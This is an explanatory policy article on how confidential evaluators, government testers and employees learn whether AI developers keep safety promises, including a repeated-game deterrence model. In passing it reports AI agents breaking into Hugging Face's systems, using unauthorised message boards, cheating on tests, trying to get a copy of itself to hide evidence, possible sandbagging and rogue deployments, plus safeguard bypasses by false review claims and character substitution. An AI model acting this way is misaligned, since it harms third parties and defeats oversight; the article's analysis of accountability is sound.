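# Private signals about AI developers' safety conduct: confidential evaluators, government testers and employees

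## Safety promises, sanctions and private signals

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, publish promises to test those models for dangerous abilities and to add protections or hold back if the tests go badly. The public can check only some of these promises. A company's staff, and any government testers and outside evaluators it lets in, may know whether it ran a test properly or left a safeguard on during training. Contracts, secrecy rules or fear of dismissal limit what these people can say.

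In game theory terms, a signal is evidence, possibly mistaken, about whether the developer kept its promise. A signal is private if only some parties see it, and public if everyone sees it and knows that everyone else does too. The difference matters because those who could punish a developer for breaking its promise, such as customers, investors and regulators, mostly see only public signals.

### What developers promise

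Twelve developers had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that also tests models. All twelve frameworks describe protections for deployed models and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, beyond which the developer promises stronger safeguards. Nine state conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. OpenAI's central promise in its *Preparedness Framework* is not to deploy a model with "High" capability until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards are enough, so outsiders cannot tell from a model's release alone whether OpenAI kept its promise.

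The promises also change. METR's count still includes an older Anthropic policy, under which the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026 but did not lower any existing protection. One executive's reason, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, was that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Many of the firm commitments in the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concern disclosure. The company will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and will either follow the practices it describes there or report the deviations.

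*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance schemes, lists such one-sided revision among the chief weaknesses of voluntary commitments, along with the pressure on every developer to follow the first one that relaxes its standards. The weakness is real, but revisions are at least public. Anthropic publishes each new version with a log of changes, so anyone who thinks the new text is too weak can respond. Outsiders have nothing to respond to if a developer keeps the text but quietly stops following it.

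Courts play a small part so far. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a developer that breaks its framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The fine is tiny relative to the value of the companies it applies to. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than a millionth of the company's valuation. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

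It is also unclear how many of developers' promises the law covers. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations, and it describes the *Preparedness Framework* as including practices that go beyond them. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and deals with legal requirements in other documents. The Attorney General may therefore be unable to sue a developer that breaches only its voluntary document. Serious incidents can also fall outside the law. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Senate Bill 53 did not apply.

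When no court will enforce a safety promise, a developer that would profit from breaking it has one selfish reason to keep it, which is that others may find out and stop dealing with the company on good terms. Some developers may keep their promises out of conviction, without any enforcement, but outsiders cannot tell which ones would by reading developers' safety frameworks.

### Who knows and who can punish

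Three groups regularly hold non-public evidence about a developer's conduct. Government testers work for state institutes that examine models, often before release. Outside evaluators do similar work for private organisations, by agreement with the developer. Employees see how the company operates from the inside.

METR's list of publications shows some of what an evaluator gets to see. During 2026 its staff evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release and reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports. One staff member and a colleague from the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour, and found several new weaknesses. A customer would have no way to run that test.

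Employees can often see more than the public. Anthropic has committed to sharing its complete risk reports with at least 200 of its staff and publishes a redacted version. Those employees can compare the two versions, and Anthropic cites their ability to raise concerns as a check on its redactions.

The people who can make a breach costly are a different and much larger crowd:

- Customers can move their business to another developer.
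- Investors can sell their shares or refuse new money. For Anthropic this now includes the public stock market.
- Recruits can turn down job offers, which hurts in an industry that competes hard for a small number of researchers.
- Rival developers can abandon their own restraint in reply, or use the breach to win customers.
- Government buyers can cancel contracts.
- Regulators can fine the company or, where the law allows it, restrict what it does.

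Anthropic makes some of its commitments depend on what competitors do, but it concedes that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether the condition holds. A developer can lack this information about its rivals even though it understands the technology and hires from the same pool.

The two groups overlap somewhat. An employee who learns of a breach can resign, which is a small sanction, and an evaluator can refuse further work. A single government may test models, buy them and regulate them, but it usually does so through separate offices. The official who can sue under California's law works for a state, while the best-known testing institutes belong to national governments. The separation is sometimes deliberate. Anthropic bars the organisations that review its risk reports from having a financial stake in the company, and prefers reviewers who do not depend on its business.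 This independence makes their judgment more believable, but it also means that a reviewer who finds something alarming cannot sanction the company by selling shares and has to persuade shareholders to do so.

### Perfect, public and private monitoring

Economists have studied this situation for decades, usually to understand cartels. They model it as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice many times and can reward or punish each other for earlier actions. How well these rewards and punishments work depends on monitoring, meaning what the players learn about each other's past behaviour.

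Monitoring is *perfect* when each player sees exactly what the others did. For example, when two petrol stations post their prices on tall signs across the road from each other, each quickly sees if the other undercuts it.

Monitoring is *public* (strictly, imperfect and public) when everyone sees the same unreliable signal. Suppose two flatmates share a heating bill and have agreed to keep the thermostat low. A high bill may mean that one of them cheated or that the month was cold. Both read the same bill, and each knows that the other has read it.

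Monitoring is *private* when each player sees only its own signal. Suppose two cement suppliers have agreed on a price, and each quotes to builders over the phone. When one supplier's orders fall, it may suspect the other of giving secret discounts, but there may just be less building. The other supplier cannot see those orders and does not know that its rival is suspicious. Secret price-cutting, which George Stigler analysed in 1964, is still the standard example, and Yamamoto (2012), in *Characterizing Belief-Free Review-Strategy Equilibrium Payoffs under Conditional Independence*, cites the markets for vitamins and the feed additive lysine as real cases.

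In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) compared three kinds of monitoring in a laboratory. Pairs of subjects played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In one treatment, subjects saw each other's choices. In the other two, each choice produced a signal that was right nine times in ten. Under public monitoring, both players saw both signals. Under private monitoring, each player saw only the signal about the other's choice. Expected payoffs were the same in all three treatments.

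The third treatment removes common knowledge, which is a fact that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. Prokopovych and Smith (2004) note in *Subgame Perfect Correlated Equilibria in Repeated Games* that under public monitoring the shared record is common knowledge at every stage. The flatmates can agree to end the arrangement after two high bills in a row, and both will know when that has happened. The cement suppliers have no such shared record, and Kandori (2001) says in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* that this lack of common information is why the theory of private monitoring is so much more complex.

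Subjects in the experiment cooperated about as often under private monitoring as under the other two kinds, which is more than the theory might lead one to expect. They did so mainly by overlooking a single bad signal. This is encouraging, but the subjects played in pairs, and each had some signal about the other in every round. A customer of an AI company may have no signal about what happens in the company's training runs.

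Developers' conduct produces both public and private signals. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments that it had committed to publishing, a possible violation of California's law. Anyone can check whether a document has been published, but only people with access to an internal training run can see that it lacks a safeguard. Prokopovych and Smith observe that players who publicly announce what they saw create the shared record that private monitoring lacks. An evaluator does this by publishing a finding, but not by sending it to the developer in a confidential memo.

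### When a breach does not pay

A small model shows how much depends on whether private evidence gets out. A developer earns *v* in every period because customers and others trust it. In any period it can break its promise for a one-time gain of *g* on top of *v*. With probability *p* the sanctioners find out and punish the breach, and the developer loses *v* in every later period. Otherwise the game goes on as before. The discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, is the value to the developer today of a unit of income next period.

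If the developer keeps its promise, it can look forward to future income of *dv* + *d*²*v* + *d*³*v* and so on, which adds up to *dv*/(1−*d*). A breach puts this whole sum at risk with probability *p*. So the breach does not pay as long as

*d* · *p* · *v* / (1 − *d*) ≥ *g*.

The left side is the expected loss and the right side is the gain. The same condition also deters a developer from cheating in every period until it is caught, because after an undetected breach it faces the same choice again. With *p* = 1 and *v* = 1, the condition becomes *d* ≥ *g*/(1+*g*), the threshold that Aoyagi and colleagues give for cooperation under perfect monitoring.

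For example, suppose *v* is 10 and *d* is 0.9, so that future trust is worth 0.9 × 10 / 0.1 = 90, and a breach gains the developer 20. To deter a breach, sanctioners have to catch and punish it with a probability of at least 20/90, or about 0.22. If public signals alone expose a breach one time in ten, the expected loss is 9, which is less than the gain of 20, so a developer that cares only about money breaks its promise.

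Add an informed party, such as an evaluator with good access, who detects a breach with probability 0.8, independently of the public signals. The finding reaches people who can act on it with probability *r*, the disclosure probability. The public signals miss nine breaches in ten, and of those the informed party brings a share of 0.8*r* to light, so

*p* = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8*r* = 0.1 + 0.72*r*.

For *p* to reach 0.22, *r* has to be about 0.17, which means about one finding in six has to get out. If none does, the evaluator's excellent access adds nothing to deterrence.

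The threshold of one in six depends heavily on the other numbers, which are all illustrative. Nobody has measured them for any real developer.

| Change to the example | Value of future trust at risk | *p* needed | *r* needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Developer more patient (*d* = 0.95) | 190 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Developer less patient (*d* = 0.8) | 40 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Sanction removes only half of *v* | 45 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
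| Breach gains 40 | 90 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Breach gains 80 | 90 | 0.89 | Impossible |

In the last case even complete openness fails, because *p* cannot exceed 0.82. The detection rate and *r* appear in the formula only as a product, so an evaluator who catches 40% of breaches instead of 80% needs twice the chance of being heard, about 0.34.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a rare look at what safeguards require, and so at what *g* might consist of. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company extended its monitoring of models in training, which used computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. It also stopped one kind of training on its upcoming models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. A developer that promised these measures but quietly skipped them would save both computing power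 and time, and the time would probably be worth more.

Patience, *d*, also matters. In the laboratory, Aoyagi and colleagues ended each game with a probability of 0.1 after every round, which has the same effect as a *d* of 0.9 because players give less weight to a future that may not come. Hashim and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that by some estimates AI could be training its own, more powerful successors by the following summer. A developer that believes this, and expects the race to be decided soon afterwards, has little reason to protect its reputation for 2030. As *d* approaches 1, by contrast, the necessary *p* shrinks towards zero. This is the idea behind the folk theorems, which show that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any mutually beneficial outcome in a repeated game.

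The published model most similar to this one is in *Trust or Check?* (2026), which treats AI users and developers as players in a repeated game and finds that stronger punishment makes safe development more attractive in the long run. Users in that game can pay to monitor developers, but real customers cannot buy the inside access needed to check most of the promises in a safety framework.

### What the model leaves out

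The model first leaves out false alarms. Its signals appear only after a real breach, whereas actual evaluators make mistakes and actual employees bear grudges. *Topics in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) presents a general result that shows why this matters. The gain from any deviation that players can deter is at most the square root of the product of three things: patience, in the form *d*/(1−*d*), the ease of detecting the deviation, and how much payoffs vary while everyone behaves. When detection is poor, deterrence therefore requires that honest players sometimes suffer because of bad luck.

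The model also treats the sanctioners as a single body that acts once it knows. In practice, a developer loses only part of *v* when one customer leaves, and customers may hesitate to leave unless they expect others to do the same, so a confidential finding that reaches only a few of them may achieve very little. The model also holds *r* fixed, although a developer that writes the evaluator's contract has some control over it.

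Finally, the developer in the model knows when it is breaking a promise, but a real developer may not. OpenAI was not monitoring the AI model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what that model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (quoted in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI adds that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous and did not cover every run in which models used tools. Whether or not that broke any promise, a developer could break one in the same way, without weighing *g* against anything. The threat of sanctions might still make a company check its own work more carefully. But an informed outsider who finds a lapse the developer has not noticed is useful even if they tell only the developer, which can then fix the problem.

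## What government testers see and what they may publish

The United States and Britain run the two best-known government institutes for testing AI models. The American one opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most documents about it still use the name CAISI. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The British one, the AI Security Institute, belongs to the government's science and technology department. Both test models from the same few American companies, and neither can force a company to give it access.

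### What CAISI gets to see

CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, giving NIST access to their major new models before and after release. These agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but not Meta, and said it had renegotiated the older ones to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

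None of the parties appears to have published the text of any of these agreements, so outsiders do not know whether a developer can veto a publication, or whether CAISI may tell a regulator that a developer has broken its own safety framework. The public has to rely on announcements, and these can be removed. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in the same month, the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described the three new agreements, without explanation.

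NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the best public description of what developers hand over. CAISI tests models before release, and developers frequently give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers learn little about what a model knows if it refuses every question about nerve agents, and they want to know what an attacker could get out of it if the safeguards failed. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which also gives CAISI regular feedback. The agreements allow testing on classified systems.

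This access lets testers check some of what developers promise. Suppose a developer has promised strong protections for any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Testers can use the version without safeguards to measure whether the model has reached that level, then try to break the safeguards on the version meant for release. But nothing in the announcement suggests that CAISI inspects training logs or checks how a developer monitors its models internally, so it would probably miss a developer that quietly skipped monitoring a training run.

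### What CAISI publishes

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It has published about half a dozen. Two of those date from 2024, when the American and British institutes jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

The others all concern Chinese models. CAISI tested several DeepSeek models in 2025 and concluded in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that they lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. Later that year it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In May 2026 it published its results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which trailed the American frontier by about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. It also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3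 with the British institute, using American models for comparison. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5.

The ratio is rough, because one report can cover several models and CAISI has not published a list of the 40. The choice of models is more informative than the ratio. CAISI has published tests of DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 Thinking, which anyone with enough computing power can download and test again. It appears to have published no tests since 2024 of unreleased OpenAI models with their safeguards removed, which very few people can test. Its reports have helped businesses considering Chinese models, but customers and investors have learned almost nothing from them about whether American developers keep their promises.

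In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented a new executive order on AI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, still said the centre had stopped publishing its research. By then CAISI had no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

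One result reached the public through a private partner, Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models. In October 2026 Scale released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with CAISI. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it and found that they mostly answered even when they recognised that a question might serve a harmful purpose, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). This finding is a useful warning about safeguards across the industry, but it does not show whether any one developer kept its promise.

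### Who decides what CAISI may publish

The executive order behind the June pause shifted some of the work to the intelligence agencies. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in the Federal Register, told several departments to set up a "classified benchmarking process" for the hacking abilities of AI models. The departments are to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate." The next sentence leaves "such a determination" to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). The phrase may refer only to deciding which models are dangerous enough to fall under the order. Senator Ted Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, takes it to cover the sharing of results too, and asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible." On either reading, the order makes no provision for telling customers or investors.

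The administration has also kept the rules of the new tests secret. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the administration announced in August 2026 that it had finalised a voluntary testing framework, but did not release the document, the metrics or a start date. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) shows that officials had blacked out nearly everything on those pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that around the start of November a White House office declined to produce key documents, despite an earlier agreement with the nonprofit.

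Leaked results are harder to use when the test criteria are secret. An investor who heard that a model had "failed the government's test" would not know whether it failed because its safeguards were weak or just because it was very good at hacking, a capability the developer may never have promised to prevent.

### What the British institute sees and publishes

The AI Security Institute also has no direct regulatory powers, so it depends on developers' consent. The British government has published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but these are broad statements of intent. The detailed terms on which the institute tests models do not appear to be public.

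The UK AI Security Institute tests models before and after release. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name in February 2025, describes how it gives developers feedback so that they can strengthen their safeguards, and keeps the government informed about emerging risks. Automated tests take a few days. If they turn up something worrying, staff move on to more careful work lasting one or two weeks, and in the most serious cases to several weeks of testing by outside experts or studies with human volunteers. The American executive order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before its developer shares it with other trusted partners, which may be too short for the most thorough tests.

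The institute also warned that it could not certify any system as safe because the science was too young. Testers may miss some of what a model can do, and a model might someday fail a test on purpose. A private signal from a government tester is therefore more reliable when it is bad news. If testers break a safeguard, they have shown that it can be broken, but if they fail, a more skilled or patient attacker might still succeed.

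The British institute publishes more than CAISI, but it often leaves the models unnamed, which protects developers because customers cannot punish a company they cannot identify. Besides the two joint tests of 2024, it published an evaluation of the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. However, it did not name the four large language models it reported on in 2024. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models and does not name them either.

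Many findings come out in the system cards that developers publish when they release a model. A system card describes the model's abilities, tests and known weaknesses. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute, and none from CAISI. The cards link findings to a named company, but the developer writes them, and readers cannot tell whether it left anything out.

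Some tests have remained private. When Anthropic launched the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it announced that the British institute had tested the model beforehand and shared the results with its American counterpart, but the full results were never published. The British institute also has not published a complete list of its tests, so outsiders cannot work out what share led to a public report.

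Resources may explain part of the difference between the two institutes. Transformer reported that the British institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. But money cannot explain why CAISI stopped issuing reports it was already able to produce.

### Classification, trade secrets and voluntary access

Classification is the most severe of several legal barriers facing a government tester who wants to speak out. Once officials classify a result, passing it to a journalist or customer can be a crime, and Britain's Official Secrets Act creates similar risks. The 2026 order classifies American benchmarking of hacking abilities from the start, so the results most relevant to national security are the least likely to reach the public.

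Unclassified results have some protection too. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. The Freedom of Information Act also lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information obtained from a company. That exemption fairly clearly covers a developer's description of its training methods, but it less clearly covers a score that CAISI's own staff produced, because the score did not come from the company. However, the 2026 order requires the government to accept "appropriate" nondisclosure terms in exchange for early access, and a developer could use those terms to restrict test results.

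Because access is voluntary, officials have a practical reason to keep quiet about what they find. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval before release. A developer that dislikes how the government handles a finding can decline to submit its next model, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out. In mid-2026 a House committee took up the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI's role into law. According to Transformer, the bill would raise CAISI's budget to $20 million and otherwise leave its work much the same. That would protect the centre from a hostile administration but would not require developers to submit their models.

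Government testers can share findings with other governments more easily than with the public. The two institutes have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model tests, and they have tested models jointly. As the exchange of June 2024 shows, a British tester with no power over an American company can inform American officials, who do have some. But this sharing informs only governments, and officials who receive a confidential result from an ally normally need the ally's permission to pass it on.

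### What a government can do with a finding it keeps to itself

A government's simplest response to a flaw is to tell the developer. In earlier work with Anthropic, CAISI found that testers could get past the company's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed both weaknesses, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The fixes required no public threat. This is probably the best evidence that secret testing improves safety, but Anthropic had its own reasons to fix these flaws. A developer that had deliberately weakened a safeguard to save money might respond differently.

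A government is also a large customer and can refuse to buy. There is no clear public case of the American government dropping a developer because of a CAISI finding. In the best-known use of its buying power, it punished a developer for keeping a restriction in place. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian," SecureWorld reports.

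The US government's strongest tool so far has been export control. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own employees, could use the company's Mythos and Fable models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic disabled access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). It withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports.

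A government can impose a heavy sanction at short notice without explaining itself to the public, but it is much less clear that private test results led to this one. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days earlier, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer concluded that these evaluations had little influence on the decision, which it attributed to a struggle among officials and business leaders with access to the president. It also found that CAISI had only a minor role when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

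A sanction that depends on politics can weaken deterrence, and the earlier model of a developer's choice shows by how much. In the basic example, trust earned the developer 10 per period, a breach gained it 20, and the discount factor was 0.9. Sanctioners had to catch and punish a breach with a probability of at least 0.22. Now suppose that an honest developer also has a 10% chance in each period of suffering the same permanent loss for unrelated reasons. This has two effects:

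- Trust becomes less valuable, because the developer may lose it anyway. The future income at stake falls from 90 to 0.9 × 10 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 47.
- Part of the risk no longer depends on the developer's behaviour. If *p* is the chance of punishment after a breach, breaking the promise adds only *p* − 0.1 to the danger.

A developer now gains nothing overall from a breach only if (*p* − 0.1) × 47 is at least 20, so *p* must be at least about 0.52. Real sanctions are often milder, and Anthropic got its access back in less than three weeks. But arbitrary punishment still gives a developer less reason to behave well, even if the government also punishes real breaches.

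Secrecy adds to the problem because others who could penalize a developer, such as its customers, cannot interpret what they see. Anthropic's customers knew in June that the government had acted, but they could not read the order and had no published test to compare it with. They could not tell whether the company had broken a promise, built something unusually dangerous or angered officials in Washington.

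The administration's next step relied less on government testers. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies would set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them and have a board committee review the auditor's reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). President Trump called the accord "morally binding." The audits could uncover breaches that CAISI cannot see, but the reports go to the company's own board.

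### Whether the secrecy is justified

Some of the information is dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how testers got a model to give instructions for a chemical weapon would help others do the same. The British institute notes that planning such tests often requires highly sensitive information about how harm could be done and who might do it. Confidentiality also gives a developer time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it, as with ordinary software.

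This is a good argument for leaving out methods, and sometimes for delaying a report, but a much weaker one for withholding the fact that a test took place or whether the developer fixed what the testers found. The system cards that mention the British institute's discoveries suggest that developers can disclose that a vulnerability exists without explaining how to exploit it. And if a developer has broken a promise, for example by releasing a model before finishing the tests it had committed to, saying so need not help an attacker.

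Officials also have to worry that if they published every bad result, developers might hand over fewer models, or only those they expected to do well. Confidential testing can at least get some flaws fixed. Yet developers have continued to give the British institute their models even though it publishes more. Perhaps they value its technical help, or tolerate its reports because so many are anonymous or appear in documents that the developers write themselves. It is hard to know how much more openness they would accept, since neither government seems to have routinely published damaging findings about named companies.

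Critics of the American approach worry about what officials may do when nobody can check them. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the lawsuit, told Marcus that secret criteria, known only to powerful political and economic actors, invite corruption, abuse and avoidable mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs solely on faith in institutions. These concerns are stronger now that CAISI's staff may answer informally to the White House. If CAISI says nothing about a model, the tests may have gone well, or officials may have found the results inconvenient.

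## What outside evaluators see and what their contracts let them say

Like government testers, outside evaluators need the developer's consent to test a model, and in return the developer can ask for limits on what they publish. The nonprofit METR has the best-documented terms because it prints many of them in its reports. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and became independent in December 2023. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, models that carry out long computer tasks on their own.

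METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. Developers cooperated in 12. The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without their developers' involvement. Outsiders learn much more about American models from METR than from CAISI, but on terms that the American developers have accepted.

### Evaluations that OpenAI had to approve

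METR published evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, roughly one without the usual restrictions. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem, which OpenAI normally hides from customers. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved.

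This access does not show how OpenAI trained a model, so METR asks the company. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes a summary of the answers. OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, that its training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning (reasoning towards goals its developers did not intend), and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them. It also made assumptions about how capable OpenAI's models could become within six months. On that subject, the public learned only that OpenAI had shared confidential information.

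METR first used these questions, which it calls an assurance checklist, with GPT-5. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its test results were not misleading. A developer that had secretly broken a promise might lie in its answers, but publishing them makes lying riskier because the developer's employees can read them and some will know whether they are true.

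METR wrote in a footnote to its GPT-5.6 Sol report that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check the text for confidential information and leave conclusions about safety alone. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight."

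METR could freely publish anything that rested only on public information, such as a test that anyone could repeat on the released model. But if it had learned from OpenAI's account of its incidents that the company had ignored one of its own safety rules, it would have needed OpenAI's approval to report that. Most evidence about whether a developer keeps its promises is non-public, so OpenAI could block much of what customers and investors would most want to know.

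METR accepts these terms partly because it thinks developers should be able to share technical details with outsiders without the details going further. It considers a check for accidental leaks of trade secrets reasonable. It also wants to try out evaluation methods now, without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. These are good reasons in a young field, since an evaluator that insisted on full freedom to publish might have seen no internal incidents. The reasons get weaker the longer the trial period lasts, and METR was still working under these terms more than ten months after GPT-5.

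OpenAI's actual cuts seem to have been small. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, listed some of them in an online comment that appears to concern the GPT-5 report. He said OpenAI had removed details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had sent the company. He also said none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions. OpenAI let METR publish some unflattering results too. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests more often than any other public model METR had run with the same software, and in one incident that OpenAI shared, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

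Freedom to publish would not have solved every problem. On 26 June, METR wrote that it took some comfort from the incidents, because they suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse behaviour too. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI took about a week to realise it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI later revealed that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. It is unclear when OpenAI first noticed these, but METR's reassurance depended on OpenAI both noticing such behaviour and reporting it. METR had warned that an ordinary pre-release test could not establish whether models were learning to evade monitoring, because that would require deep access to internal systems.

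### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has often reviewed reports in which Anthropic argues that the risk from its models is low, and published its opinion of them. For a pilot report in 2025 on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions. When METR followed up on the arguments, Anthropic supplied more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation.

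METR concluded that the redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. Readers could not have determined this themselves, because a redacted paragraph might hide a trade secret or something embarrassing. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but thought Anthropic might be overconfident about how reliably its monitoring would catch misaligned behaviour.

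A developer could show its reviewer a better text than the one it publishes. METR (2026) guarded against this when it reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6. It reviewed one version dated 11 February and another received on 3 March. It expected Anthropic to make the public text match the later version, and promised a new review if any differences materially affected its opinion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, again discusses the redactions.

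In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that Anthropic had not adequately supported a central conclusion, that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The review did not assess whether Anthropic had been right to leave non-public evidence out of the public version of its report.

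Anthropic kept working with METR anyway. METR's *Updates* list further work on the company's models and risk reports in September, October and November. This is encouraging, although a company may forgive criticism of its arguments more easily than an accusation that it broke a promise.

### The Frontier Risk Report and the silent exit

METR gained more editorial freedom with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that it published in May 2026. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could, but that they could not make one highly robust against the companies' defences.

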